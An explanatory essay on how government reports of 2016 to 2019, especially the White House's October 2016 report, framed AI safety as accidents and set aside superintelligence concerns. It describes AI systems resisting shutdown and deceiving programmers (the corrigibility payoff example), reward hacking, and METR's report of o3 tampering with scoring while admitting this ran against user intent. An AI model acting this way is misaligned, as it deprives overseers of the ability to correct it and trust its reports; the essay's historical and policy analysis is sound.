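# How Government Reports Framed AI Safety as Accidents, 2016 to 2019

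## What "accident" meant, and what governments were being asked to consider

Between 2016 and 2019, governments, parliaments and international bodies published their first general documents on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these documents discuss safety, by which officials usually meant keeping systems then in use, or about to reach the market, from behaving in ways nobody intended. During the same years, some researchers and philosophers pressed a larger worry, that very capable future systems might pursue goals their makers did not intend and that people might then be unable to correct them. Some drafters took up part of that worry, some gave reasons for setting it aside, and others did not mention it.

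### Four kinds of harm

The definition of an accident that fits most of the official texts comes from a June 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design a real-world AI system badly. Its running example is an imaginary cleaning robot. The designers reward the robot for moving a box across a room, and it knocks over a vase in its way because the reward covers only the box. The software does what the designers specified, but causes harm they neither intended nor expected. The paper divides the subject into five research problems and mentions in passing that public discussion often calls the whole subject "AI safety".

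Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. A fraudster who sends automated phishing messages with a synthetic copy of someone's voice is misusing AI, even if the voice software works perfectly. Amodei and colleagues call this "abuse" and leave it to others. They also distinguish abuse, such as a criminal training a hacking program, from security problems, where an attacker targets someone else's AI system, for example by fooling a face-recognition camera.

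*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) reported that AI risks were by then usually divided into accidents and misuse, and argued that this division missed a good deal. It added structural risk, which is harm that comes from the way AI changes incentives and institutions, without a faulty system or a malicious user. Its main example is nuclear deterrence. Better data processing might let one state track another's missile submarines. The second state, afraid of losing its ability to retaliate, would then have reason to escalate early in a crisis, and a war could follow without any AI system taking part in the fighting.

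Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the categories by whose behavior would have to change. That person is the malicious user in cases of misuse and the careless engineer in accidents. With structural risk, replacing any one person would barely reduce the danger. A single event can fit more than one category. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake, partly because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors.

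Long-term misalignment is the possibility that very capable future systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that nobody will be able to correct the systems. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives a deliberately crude example. Programmers tell a system to maximize people's inner satisfaction, assuming they can complain if something goes wrong. The system finds that drugging people raises satisfaction most effectively, and it resists the programmers' attempts to turn it off because that would end the drugging.

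### Why a capable system might resist correction

The argument behind that example begins with a claim in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom then argues that systems with very different goals would have reasons to take the same intermediate steps. A system can do more for its present goal if it is still running next year and still has that goal, so it has reason to avoid being switched off or changed, even without spite or a love of power. Soares and colleagues apply this to programmers who make a mistake. If they meant to give a system goal *U\** but gave it goal *U*, a switch to *U\** would be a loss as measured by *U*. A system that maximizes *U* therefore has an incentive to prevent the switch, even if it knows that the programmers meant *U\**. This did not matter with the software of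 2015, because anyone who found a bug could stop the program and edit it. The difficulty begins when a system is capable enough to deceive its programmers or disable the controls. In the worst case, it would behave as they wished until they could no longer interfere.

Soares and colleagues used a small model to show why it is hard to build a reliable off switch. The programmers give the system one payoff for doing its task and another for shutting down when they press a button. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the task is worth 100, shutting down is worth 0, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The system's expected payoff is then 50. If deceiving the programmers lowers the task's value by 1 point and cuts the probability of a press to 0.1, the expected payoff rises to 0.9 × 99, or 89.1, so the system has an incentive to deceive them. Now suppose shutting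 down is worth 200. The expected payoff is 150 if the system does not interfere, but 189.9 if it alarms the programmers in a way that lowers the task's value by 1 point and raises the probability of a press to 0.9. Setting the two payoffs equal removes both incentives in this simple case. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that also met their other conditions, one of which was that any new system the first one builds must also shut down when the button is pressed.

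In 2015 this was all theory. It assumed agents that consistently maximize some quantity, and Soares and colleagues acknowledged that systems with general intelligence at or above the human level did not exist and might not for some time. They argued for starting early so that people would understand how to correct such a system before building one that could evade correction.

### One fault, two descriptions

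A wrong objective fits the accounts of both accidents and misalignment. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a textbook example about a robot vacuum cleaner. Its designers ask it to clean up as much dirt as possible, but it can empty its own container, so it keeps dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Amodei and colleagues would call this an accident if it did any harm, since a wrong objective is the first cause of accidents they discuss. They note that such an objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Bostrom or Soares would see the vacuum cleaner as misalignment on a small scale, though it is harmless because its owner can switch it off.

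Russell and colleagues treat the household case and the long-term case under one heading, "validity", meaning whether a system that meets its formal requirements still does things people do not want. They add that the same failures could do correspondingly more harm in more powerful systems. Amodei and colleagues also include the long-term case in their discussion of accidents, describing a superintelligent agent (one far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) with a badly specified objective as an extreme scenario. They advise against dwelling on such scenarios because accidents can be discussed productively without them, and invoking them can lead to speculation that lacks precision. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which announced the paper on Google's research blog, more bluntly called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

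An official could therefore borrow the definition of an accident, the examples and the call for research without considering whether a system would resist correction. The definition is wide enough to include long-term misalignment, but the accident framing excludes it by covering only systems now being built or deployed. A drafter who kept the definition but dropped the researchers' interest in future systems was narrowing what they had written. Olah described the five problems as minor at the time but said they would matter for future systems, and Amodei and colleagues wanted an approach that would stay relevant as autonomous systems grew more powerful.

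### The public debate of 2014 to 2016

Officials who began work on AI policy in 2016 did so after two years of loud public argument. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in July 2014. The Oxford Martin School's notice of the book, also titled *Superintelligence* (2014), says that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and that the fate of people could come to depend on machines in the same way. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book. Many newspaper writers responded to it by listing what current AI could not do, but Brundage pointed out in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously* that this missed the argument. Bostrom accepted that superintelligent machines might be decades away, but held that making them safe was hard enough to justify starting work at once.

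Brundage's review also covers better objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate skills, so no single project could improve all of them much faster than the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending on a technology determines how fast it advances. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, suggested that growing complexity might stall AI research. These objections concern how fast and how far machine intelligence might rise. They give some reason to think the problem is less urgent, but they do not address the argument that a capable system with a wrong goal has reason to resist correction.

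In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks to humanity's survival, held a conference in Puerto Rico and then released an open letter. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories. The number of signatories later passed 8,000. Within days of the letter's release, Elon Musk promised $10 million for research along its lines, according to a report at the time by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

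The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was mildly worded. It asks for research to make AI robust and beneficial, explains that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and does not use the word "superintelligence". An official who read only the letter would have found a request for dependable engineering. The mild wording probably helped it attract Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared the worst outcomes, as well as Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and most of the senior people in the field. The long-term argument was in the attached research agenda by Russell and colleagues. It discusses systems that avoid being shut down, and it quotes a 2008–09 panel of AI researchers who were skeptical of an "intelligence explosion" (rapid, sustained self-improvement by machines) but still wanted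 more work on preventing unexpected behavior. Russell and colleagues compare the spending they propose to home insurance, which makes sense even when a fire is unlikely.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, made AI's progress visible to everyone else. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and then beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the audience for the Seoul match at more than 200 million and calls the result a decade ahead of its time. DeepMind trained the program on thousands of expert games and then had it play against versions of itself, so much of its skill came from trial and error. One of its winning moves in the second game had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played.

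Experts had badly misjudged the pace of progress before the match, which was a reason to distrust confident claims that general AI (a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks) was far off. But AlphaGo could only play Go, so people could also draw the opposite lesson. AlphaGo's training used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Three months after the match, Amodei and colleagues named the rise of this method as one reason why research on accidents was becoming more necessary.

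### How much weight each kind of document carries

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) sets out the sitting administration's view of AI. It came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates American science and technology policy across the executive branch, and it made recommendations to federal agencies and others. Such recommendations are not law, and a new president can drop them, but they can lead to further work. The White House published a follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, in December 2016.

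The October report had a companion research plan. EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a notice from an American privacy group, describes it as a strategic plan for federally funded research and development. The plan takes effect through funding agencies rather than regulation, and researchers whose problem does not appear in it may have a harder time getting grants.

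British select committees are groups of members of parliament who choose a subject, gather written and oral evidence, and publish their findings. The departmental committees of the House of Commons have up to 11 members, according to the UK Parliament. A report commits only the committee. Ministers answer in a separate document, normally within 60 days, though the Institute for Government, a London research organization, notes that they often take longer. The deadline is a convention. Westminster Brief's *Point of Order* reproduces an exchange in which the chair of the Commons told a member that the chair had no power to make a department respond. A committee's recommendation on AI safety therefore shows what some members of parliament concluded from the evidence, and the government's reply shows whether ministers agreed.

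Advisory principles describe how people ought to build and use AI. A government may write them itself or appoint experts to do so, and companies face no legal penalty for ignoring them. They matter mostly because the drafters of later laws and contracts can adopt their vocabulary. Binding rules, such as statutes, regulations and orders inside a ministry, are ones that some authority can enforce. They usually cover a single product or organization, so it means little when a rule about cars omits superintelligence, but it means more when a general report on the future of AI does.

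### Left out, softened or deferred

Drafters who do not fully adopt a concern can leave it out, soften it or defer it. They leave it out if their document never indicates that anyone held it, even though the concern falls within the document's subject and they could be expected to know of it. After January 2015, it is fair to assume that anyone who wrote a general document on AI knew of the concern.

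Drafters soften a concern when they keep some of its language but drop what made it distinct. For example, a request for research on systems that have no incentive to resist shutdown might become a request for systems that are reliable or "work as intended". A text that preserves the concern about long-term misalignment still includes the possibility that a system will act to prevent its own correction.

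Deferral means naming a risk and explaining why it should not shape policy yet. Drafters may argue that the systems in question are too far off, or that work on present-day accidents is the best preparation for them. Readers can test these reasons and revisit them when the facts change. When a report does not mention the risk at all, readers cannot tell from the text whether the drafters thought the worry foolish, feared ridicule, or ran out of room. They would need outside evidence, such as testimony or the drafters' later accounts.

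## The White House report of October 2016: safety as unintended behavior

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the preparatory work for *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It held its workshops in public and published the letters it received, so readers can trace some of the report's phrases back to the researchers who offered them.

### The workshops and the letters

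OSTP announced the project in May 2016. It planned four public workshops but co-hosted five, in Seattle, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, New York and Washington, D.C. The National Science and Technology Council says more than 2,000 people attended. Ed Felten, the deputy U.S. chief technology officer, co-chaired the subcommittee that wrote the report.

The workshop on safety and control was held at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on June 28. Spice (2016), in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, announced 17 technical experts. The organizer was William Scherlis, director of the university's software research institute, who wanted to build safety and control into the engineering of AI systems while the field was still young. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), many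 technical leaders believed that confidence in safety was the main limit on using AI. The White House report's section on safety opens with almost the same point, which it attributes to experts at the workshops, though the invitation had already described safety as an engineering problem.

The drafters wrote that Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, spoke at this workshop. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists Amodei as a speaker in a technical session on June 27, the day before the public event. Andrew Moore, the university's dean of computer science, whom the report also cites, spoke at the same session. The drafters seem to have treated the two days as one event.

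OSTP also asked the public for written comments. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed eleven topics, the third being "the safety and control issues for AI", and gave people until July 22 to send up to 2,000 words. OSTP did not ask about superintelligence. Felten and Lyons (2016) released the 161 responses in September and described the senders as individuals, academics, non-profit organizations and companies. The quality varied. One person wrote only to recommend "Clarke's three laws", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

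### Who argued for the short term

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, opened the Seattle workshop by arguing that there was plenty of time to deal with general AI and that current effort should go to issues such as jobs and privacy. According to *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (Conn, 2016), this set the tone for the day. But when someone in the audience pressed the point, Etzioni predicted that software would behave unexpectedly more often as it became more complex. Conn watched four of the workshops and described a similar pattern in *Transcript* (2016), which accompanies an August interview with Amodei. Researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then described problems of control, transparency and bias in their own work. Conn was an interested party, as an employee of the Future of Life Institute, which wanted more attention to long-term risk.

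Several organizations argued for focusing on short-term concerns in their written responses to OSTP, collected in OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, wrote that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence as Bostrom described it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked OSTP to help dispel "alarmist myths". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI depend on the idea that machines could become sentient.

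Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies long-term misalignment, rejected that last reading. In an excerpt reproduced in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, he wrote that the worry was that systems might pursue their programmed goals "all too well" when those goals differed from the intended ones, not that machines would wake up and rebel.

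Bostrom's letter proposed four research topics that were ready for funding. Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, are also among the five problems in the paper by Amodei and colleagues. The other two are value learning, or inferring what people want from their imperfect behavior, and interruptibility, which is essentially the off-switch problem that Soares and colleagues had modeled. Amodei and colleagues mention shutdown in passing as an interesting problem in its own right, but do not include it in their five. The White House report quotes the five problems, and its section on safety does not mention a system that resists being switched off.

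The White House's choice of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is easy to understand. Amodei told Conn's interviewer that the disagreement with people who worked on Bostrom's scenarios was tactical, and that he wanted problems researchers could test on real systems. Etzioni, a public critic of long-term worries, also praised the paper. In the letters to OSTP, X, the experimental laboratory of Google's parent company, said the paper had identified the right technical challenges, and Google cited it too. Neither company was disinterested, since three of the paper's six authors worked at Google.

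### From the closed world to the open world

The report's section "Safety and Control" begins with the standard that practitioners should not deploy a system unless they can reach justified confidence that it is safe and controllable. None of the four recommendations at the end of the chapter makes this a requirement.

The report then explains why such confidence is hard to get. Developers build and test a system in the "closed world" of the laboratory, where they control what it encounters. In use, it enters an "open world", where it must adapt gracefully to objects and situations that nobody anticipated if it is to be safe. This explains well why a system that passes its tests can still fail in use, and it leads into the example of the cleaning robot, whose five problems the National Science and Technology Council quotes in full.

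The first problem is negative side effects, such as the broken vase. The robot's designers could penalize it for breaking vases, but they cannot list everything else it should leave alone. Amodei and colleagues consider a general penalty on change, measured as the distance between the room's present state and its starting state. A robot with this penalty would also have reason to stop people from changing the room. The penalty could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This avoids the problem, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box.

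Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the designer wanted. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision, cover the mess with something it cannot see through, or hide from people who would point out new messes.

Scalable oversight concerns goals that are impractical to check often. The robot should throw away candy wrappers but keep a stray cellphone. Amodei remarked in the interview that nobody would buy a robot that asked its owner questions every two minutes, so it has to learn from a few answers. The distinctions can be subtle, since a concert ticket becomes rubbish only after the concert.

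Safe exploration is about the harm a system can do while it learns. The robot should try different ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Amodei's real-world example was a robot helicopter learning to fly, which can't learn any more after it crashes.

The last problem is robustness to distributional shift, which means behaving well when conditions differ from those in training. In the White House report, habits the robot learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office. In the current version of the paper, the robot moves from the office to the factory, so the report's drafters probably quoted an earlier version.

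Amodei and colleagues had sorted these problems by cause. With side effects and reward hacking, the designer specifies the wrong objective. With scalable oversight, the designer can recognize the right objective, but checking against it often is impractical. With the last two, the objective is right but the learning goes wrong. The White House drafters quoted the list without these categories, although the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposed new regulation, had summarized them in its letter.

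The omission matters because the move to the open world explains some of the problems much better than others. It fits distributional shift almost exactly and safe exploration fairly well. It fits badly chosen rewards less well, because a robot with such a reward could switch off its camera even in a laboratory its designers knew in detail.

### What "common sense" leaves out

After the list, the report comments that a system's intelligence can be "deep but narrow". A robot might be superhuman at finding dirt and still not know to keep a wet mop away from an outlet. The report suggests that one way to describe the overall problem is to ask how people can give intelligent machines common sense.

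The report does not attribute the phrase, but AI researchers were using similar language at the time. Amodei and colleagues write that a designer who asks for a task usually wants it done subject to "common-sense constraints". Amodei also used the term in the August interview to explain side effects. AAAI's letter to OSTP put commonsense knowledge first among the fundamental questions in AI research and called it important for systems in open environments.

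The phrase suits the electrical outlet, the example the report uses. A robot that knew the danger of touching an outlet with a wet mop would have a reason to stay away. Knowledge would also help with the cellphone and the candy wrapper, but less with the vase, because a robot can know that vases break and that people mind, and still have a reward function that gives this no weight.

The phrase is misleading when applied to reward hacking. The robot that covers its camera has found the easiest way to get its reward, and understanding the room better would help it find others. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. In the interview, Amodei compared the robot to a dishonest cleaner who shoves the mess into a closet where the customer will not look. That cleaner has plenty of common sense and knows exactly what the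 customer wants, but has no reason to do it.

The summary therefore turns a problem about what a system is trying to do into one about what it knows. That sounds more reassuring, since one would expect systems to know more as AI improves. The summary also leaves out the point Soares had made to OSTP that summer.

The drafters offered the phrase as only one description, and it was a reasonable account of the systems they could observe. A program that earned points in a video game by some absurd route did not know what the game was about. Later systems showed that a model can recognize what the user intends and still act against it. METR, an organization that tests AI models, described an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one test, the testers asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast program. Instead, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer the scoring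 system had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing. When the testers asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference.

On some tasks o3 did think it had done what users wanted, and METR acknowledges that models may treat such tests as games in which unusual solutions are welcome. But ignorance no longer explains the ten answers. METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

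### Safety engineering as the remedy

The report's remedy comes from older industries. People who build aircraft, power plants, bridges and vehicles know how to verify that a system meets its formal specification and validate that it meets its users' real needs. They can also build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and they know how to manage risk and explain it to others. The report adds that machine learning was still as much art as science. Engineering fields typically begin as a craft, pass through a commercial stage with rules of thumb, and mature once they have established theory and professional training. Recommendation 19 therefore asks AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to work together toward "a mature field of AI safety engineering".

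AAAI's letter had used nearly the same words, calling for a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" that would learn from safety practice in other fields. The National Science and Technology Council credits the idea to discussion at the Pittsburgh workshop, where AAAI's president, Tom Dietterich, spoke. The idea could have come from AAAI through either the letter or Dietterich, though others at the workshop may well have said the same.

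AAAI had asked for more than the report included. It wanted funding for the new discipline, but Recommendation 19 does not mention money and is addressed to professions rather than to any federal agency. (The companion research plan deals with federal research.) AAAI also warned that AI systems could make decisions faster and on a larger scale than people could monitor, and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of those decisions in some settings. The section on safety does not address this.

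AAAI wanted to borrow from other fields because it considered losing control of an AI system "no different" from losing control of any other autonomous system. The value of borrowing depends largely on whether that is true. It seems true for the mop and the factory floor, and a safety case would probably catch many such faults. Verification is weaker against a wrong objective, because the robot that covers its camera meets its specification perfectly. Validation is supposed to catch that kind of error, but someone first has to notice the difference between what the users asked for and what they need.

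Moore told the workshop that, since nobody could see inside the algorithms well enough, the best protection was to write a long list of possible bad outcomes and build a specialized test for each. The Future of Life Institute argues in its letter, which MIRI also excerpts, that people cannot reliably think of what they have forgotten to consider. Andrew Critch of MIRI told OSTP that developers needed the habits of computer security, where specialists spend much of their effort trying to break their own systems. Critch also thought that trial and error, though useful in 2016, would be the wrong way to finish building a superintelligent machine.

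Later writers still draw on the engineering tradition but rely on it less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) accepts that parts of general software safety engineering apply to AI but argues that developers cannot depend on those methods alone.

### Why the report joins fairness to safety

The same chapter of the White House report also covers discrimination, and it says that fairness and safety are related at a technical level. In both cases, according to the report, practitioners try to prevent intentional discrimination or failure, avoid unintended consequences, and produce evidence that justifies confidence in the system. The executive summary leaves out intentional harm and gives the shared aim as avoiding "unintended behavior".

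The report bases this link on the argument that good intentions are not enough. It rejects what it calls a common misconception, that complex algorithms always do what their designers choose, so that bias appears only if the designers are biased. Its first example comes from Moritz Hardt, a Google researcher whose work on bias the company's letter had praised. Hardt imagined a model that learns to tell real names from false ones, which an online service might use to cancel accounts. Invented names are often unusual, so the model learns to treat any first name that occurs only once in its data as a sign of a false name.

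Suppose that in every ethnic group, each first name belongs to one person in a thousand. In a sample with 100,000 people from the majority, each of their names appears about 100 times, and almost none is unique. If the sample has only 500 people from a minority with its own set of names, about 60 percent of them will have a first name that nobody else in the sample has. The rule then marks most of the minority as frauds because the group is small, though nobody intended this and the sample may represent the population perfectly.

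The second example was a real incident in which a photo-captioning program put the word "gorilla" on some close-up pictures of dark-skinned people. Its developers had found it accurate on a high percentage of all photos in testing, but an average can hide a rare error that does great harm. The program had no concept of race or of the history that makes the caption so offensive. The report's solution was to do more testing of how the program labeled human faces and to have people who would recognize an unacceptable label check the results.

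In Conn's transcript, Amodei described the same incident as a case of distributional shift. Many of the people in the training photographs were white, so the program was guessing about faces unlike those it was trained on. It should have detected that they were unfamiliar and responded more cautiously. The White House report treats this failure as a fairness problem and Amodei treats it as a safety problem, which is good evidence that the two are technically related.

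But some unfair systems do what their owners want. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* mentions hiring software that learns from biased past decisions and repeats them. An employer who was happy with those decisions might see nothing unintended in the result, though the rejected applicants would be no better off. The report does not address whose intentions determine whether a system's behavior is unintended.

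The link also affected the report's recommendations. Under Recommendation 16, federal agencies should take extra care with systems that help make important decisions about individuals, using evidence-based verification and validation. Under Recommendation 17, agencies should review the terms of their grants to state and local governments for such systems. Both recommendations concern fairness and call for action by officials. The cleaning robot's problems, discussed in the same chapter, led only to Recommendation 19.

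## The White House report's case for setting superintelligence aside

The White House report discusses superintelligence, meaning machines more intelligent than people, well before it gets to the cleaning robot. On pages 7 and 8, it describes the fear of such machines and explains why that fear should barely affect policy. Because the report gives its reasons for deferring the subject, readers can examine them.

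### The argument

The National Science and Technology Council begins by separating narrow AI, which handles particular applications such as translation or image recognition, from general AI. It describes a "broad chasm" between the two and adds that decades of attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow systems had made little headway. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
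2. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same" policies whether or not the fears about superintelligence are justified.
3. The best way to prepare for speculative later risks is to tackle the security, privacy and safety risks that already exist, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

Therefore, long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI should have "little impact on current policy".

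The report's case depends almost entirely on the claim that the government should adopt the same policies whether or not fears of superintelligence are justified. If that is true, officials do not need to settle that question or predict when general AI will arrive, because neither answer would change what they do. The forecast of when general AI will arrive could not support the conclusion alone, since governments already plan for pensions and nuclear waste many decades ahead. The claim about present risks mostly explains why the two sets of policies might coincide. The report does not define "near to medium term", so it is hard to tell when the argument was meant to stop applying.

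The report also accepts that prudence requires some attention to harmful superintelligence, and it calls for the government to fund long-term research. Its discussion of the subject ends by saying that the concerns should not be the "main driver" of public policy for AI. That is a much weaker claim than "little impact", because a risk can deserve a tenth of a budget without being its main driver. Many of the people who worried about superintelligence could have accepted the weaker claim.

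The report describes the fear rather vaguely, as an "intelligence explosion" that leaves people extinct or no longer in control of their destiny. It omits the argument for why machines would do this, which is that they might have the wrong goals and resist correction. It links the fear to science fiction and to "influential industry leaders", while crediting "many researchers" with a more positive view, in which people design intelligent systems to be safe and ethical helpers. The worried researchers also wanted such systems, but doubted that anyone knew how to build them.

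The report adds in a footnote that an intelligence explosion may be impossible, and that machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually after it passes the human level. That possibility is only partly reassuring, because a system with a wrong goal has a reason to resist correction however slowly its makers developed it.

### The best case for it

Experts in 2016 could not settle whether Bostrom or his critics were right. An official who was also unsure could still hire people who understood machine learning, pay for better ways to verify software, and have regulators learn to test self-driving cars. These steps would be worth taking even if superintelligence never arrived, and would probably help if it did. Rules written in 2016 for superintelligent machines, by contrast, would have rested on guesses about what those machines would be like.

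The letters to OSTP give this case some unexpected support. MIRI was among the organizations most worried about long-term misalignment, yet it recommended against broad regulation, arguing that experts were very uncertain about AI's future and that AI research could save lives in the near term. It mainly wanted technical research. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI also asked for public funding, so that researchers could start early on systems that share their users' values instead of reacting after serious problems.

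When the White House report appeared, MIRI called it "very promising" and singled out the line about investing in research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI was also pleased that the report cited its paper on the history of AI predictions. If people who thought the fears were justified mostly wanted research, and the report recommended research, then the two sets of policies really were close in 2016.

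The White House report and MIRI agreed less on what the research should be about. MIRI wanted research on safety problems such as the off switch. In Recommendation 13, the report gives an economic reason for the government to prioritize basic and long-term AI research, which is that private firms are unlikely to invest in it because they cannot capture most of the benefit. The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The same pages quote Jason Furman, chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, as worrying most that there was not enough AI.

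"Long-term research" covers work on both AI capabilities and safety. People who think the fears of superintelligence are justified have much more reason to care how the money is divided than people who think them groundless, since faster progress in capabilities leaves less time to learn how to control AI. The companion research plan has a passage on value alignment, but Recommendation 13 does not reserve any of the money for safety.

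MIRI also asked policymakers to encourage developers to cooperate, because developers who fear losing a race have more reason to cut corners on safety. An official who dismissed concerns about superintelligence would have had less reason to discourage a race, and might have wanted American companies to win it.

### Where the two sets of policies diverge

A measure has a cost *c* and brings a benefit *b* if the fears are unfounded, or a larger benefit *B* if they are justified. When *b* is greater than *c*, the measure is worth taking in either case, and when *B* is less than *c*, it is worth taking in neither. The report's argument works for both kinds of measure but fails when *c* lies between *b* and *B*, because the decision then depends on *p*, the probability that the fears are justified. The expected benefit is *pB* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which exceeds the cost when *p* is greater than (*c*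 − *b*)/(*B* − *b*).

If, to use invented numbers, a program to test self-driving cars cost $10 billion and prevented $30 billion worth of crashes, the government should pay for it whatever anyone thinks about superintelligence. Most of the report's 23 recommendations are probably like this, such as the one for a better air traffic management system.

Now suppose the government could spend the same $10 billion on methods for keeping very capable systems correctable, and that the work would take 15 years. If the fears are unfounded, the methods still add $4 billion in value to ordinary products, for a net loss of $6 billion. If the fears are justified and the methods are ready in time, they are worth $500 billion, for a net gain of $490 billion. An official should prefer paying now to never paying if the probability that the fears are justified is above 6/496, or about 1.2 percent. At a probability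 of 5 percent, starting now has an expected gain of 0.05 × 490 − 0.95 × 6, or $18.8 billion.

A third option is to wait. If a reliable warning will come 20 years before the dangerous systems do, the government can keep its money and start the program only if the warning comes, for an expected gain of 0.05 × 490, or $24.5 billion. Waiting is then the better choice. But if the warning comes only 10 years ahead, the program finishes five years late and waiting gains nothing, while starting now is still worth $18.8 billion.

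A government can sensibly put off dealing with a risk if someone is watching for it and there will be enough warning. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, applies the same reasoning to a later stage. It argues that governments need to know when to restrict development before anyone builds catastrophically dangerous systems, or even systems that can automate AI research. It also acknowledges that officials would struggle to turn benchmark scores into a level of risk, which makes it harder to rely on a clear warning.

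Irreversible harm is a separate problem. Regulators usually improve their rules after something goes wrong. Bundy's generally favorable *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017) summarizes the White House report's approach as incremental change if and when existing regulations prove inadequate. That is reasonable for cars and drones, because regulators can still change the rules even after a terrible crash. It works much less well for a system that prevents people from correcting it, because the failure that reveals the inadequate rule may also remove the chance to fix it.

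Some measures are justified only if AI becomes very powerful. Within weeks of the report's release, Hibbard (2016) proposed two in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*. The public would have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and the government would detect and analyze powerful systems much as it does nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Hibbard worried more about manipulation, unemployment and inequality of intelligence than about AI systems having the wrong goals, but the proposals still show that in 2016 people who expected more from AI could want quite different policies.

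Other readers found the reasoning sound. Bundy thought the report "wisely ignores" the fear that general AI will replace people, and restated its argument as saying that the immediate actions should be the same whether or not this happens. This version drops the word "almost", which has to cover the cases above. *The Future And Artificial Intelligence*, a HuffPost opinion piece, accepted the logic and objected only to the assumption that the concerns were long-term. But the logic depends on that assumption. In the invented example, the same wait is the best choice with 20 years' warning and worthless with 10.

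The argument shows that an official in 2016 could reasonably spend most of the available effort on present risks, but not that long-term concerns should have had little impact on the remaining effort, particularly on funding for safety research and how closely the government monitored AI progress.

### Obama's version, and the milestones

President Obama made a similar argument in an interview with *Wired*, which he was guest-editing. According to MIT News, he chose MIT Media Lab director Joi Ito to discuss AI with him, and the interview went online on October 12, 2016, the date on the report's opening letter. In the remarks MIRI quotes, Obama said general AI was still a reasonably long way off and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He also saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence was approaching.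 He thought that if it took three or five decades to arrive, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and figure it out.

Obama was more explicit than the report that deferral requires people to notice general AI approaching early enough to act. The report makes three recommendations for detecting its approach. Under Recommendation 10, the subcommittee that wrote the report should monitor AI and report regularly to senior officials, especially about milestones. It should also keep the list of milestones current and consider telling the public about developments. Under Recommendation 11, the government should watch for the same milestones abroad. Under Recommendation 12, industry should keep the government informed of its progress, including milestones that companies expect to reach soon.

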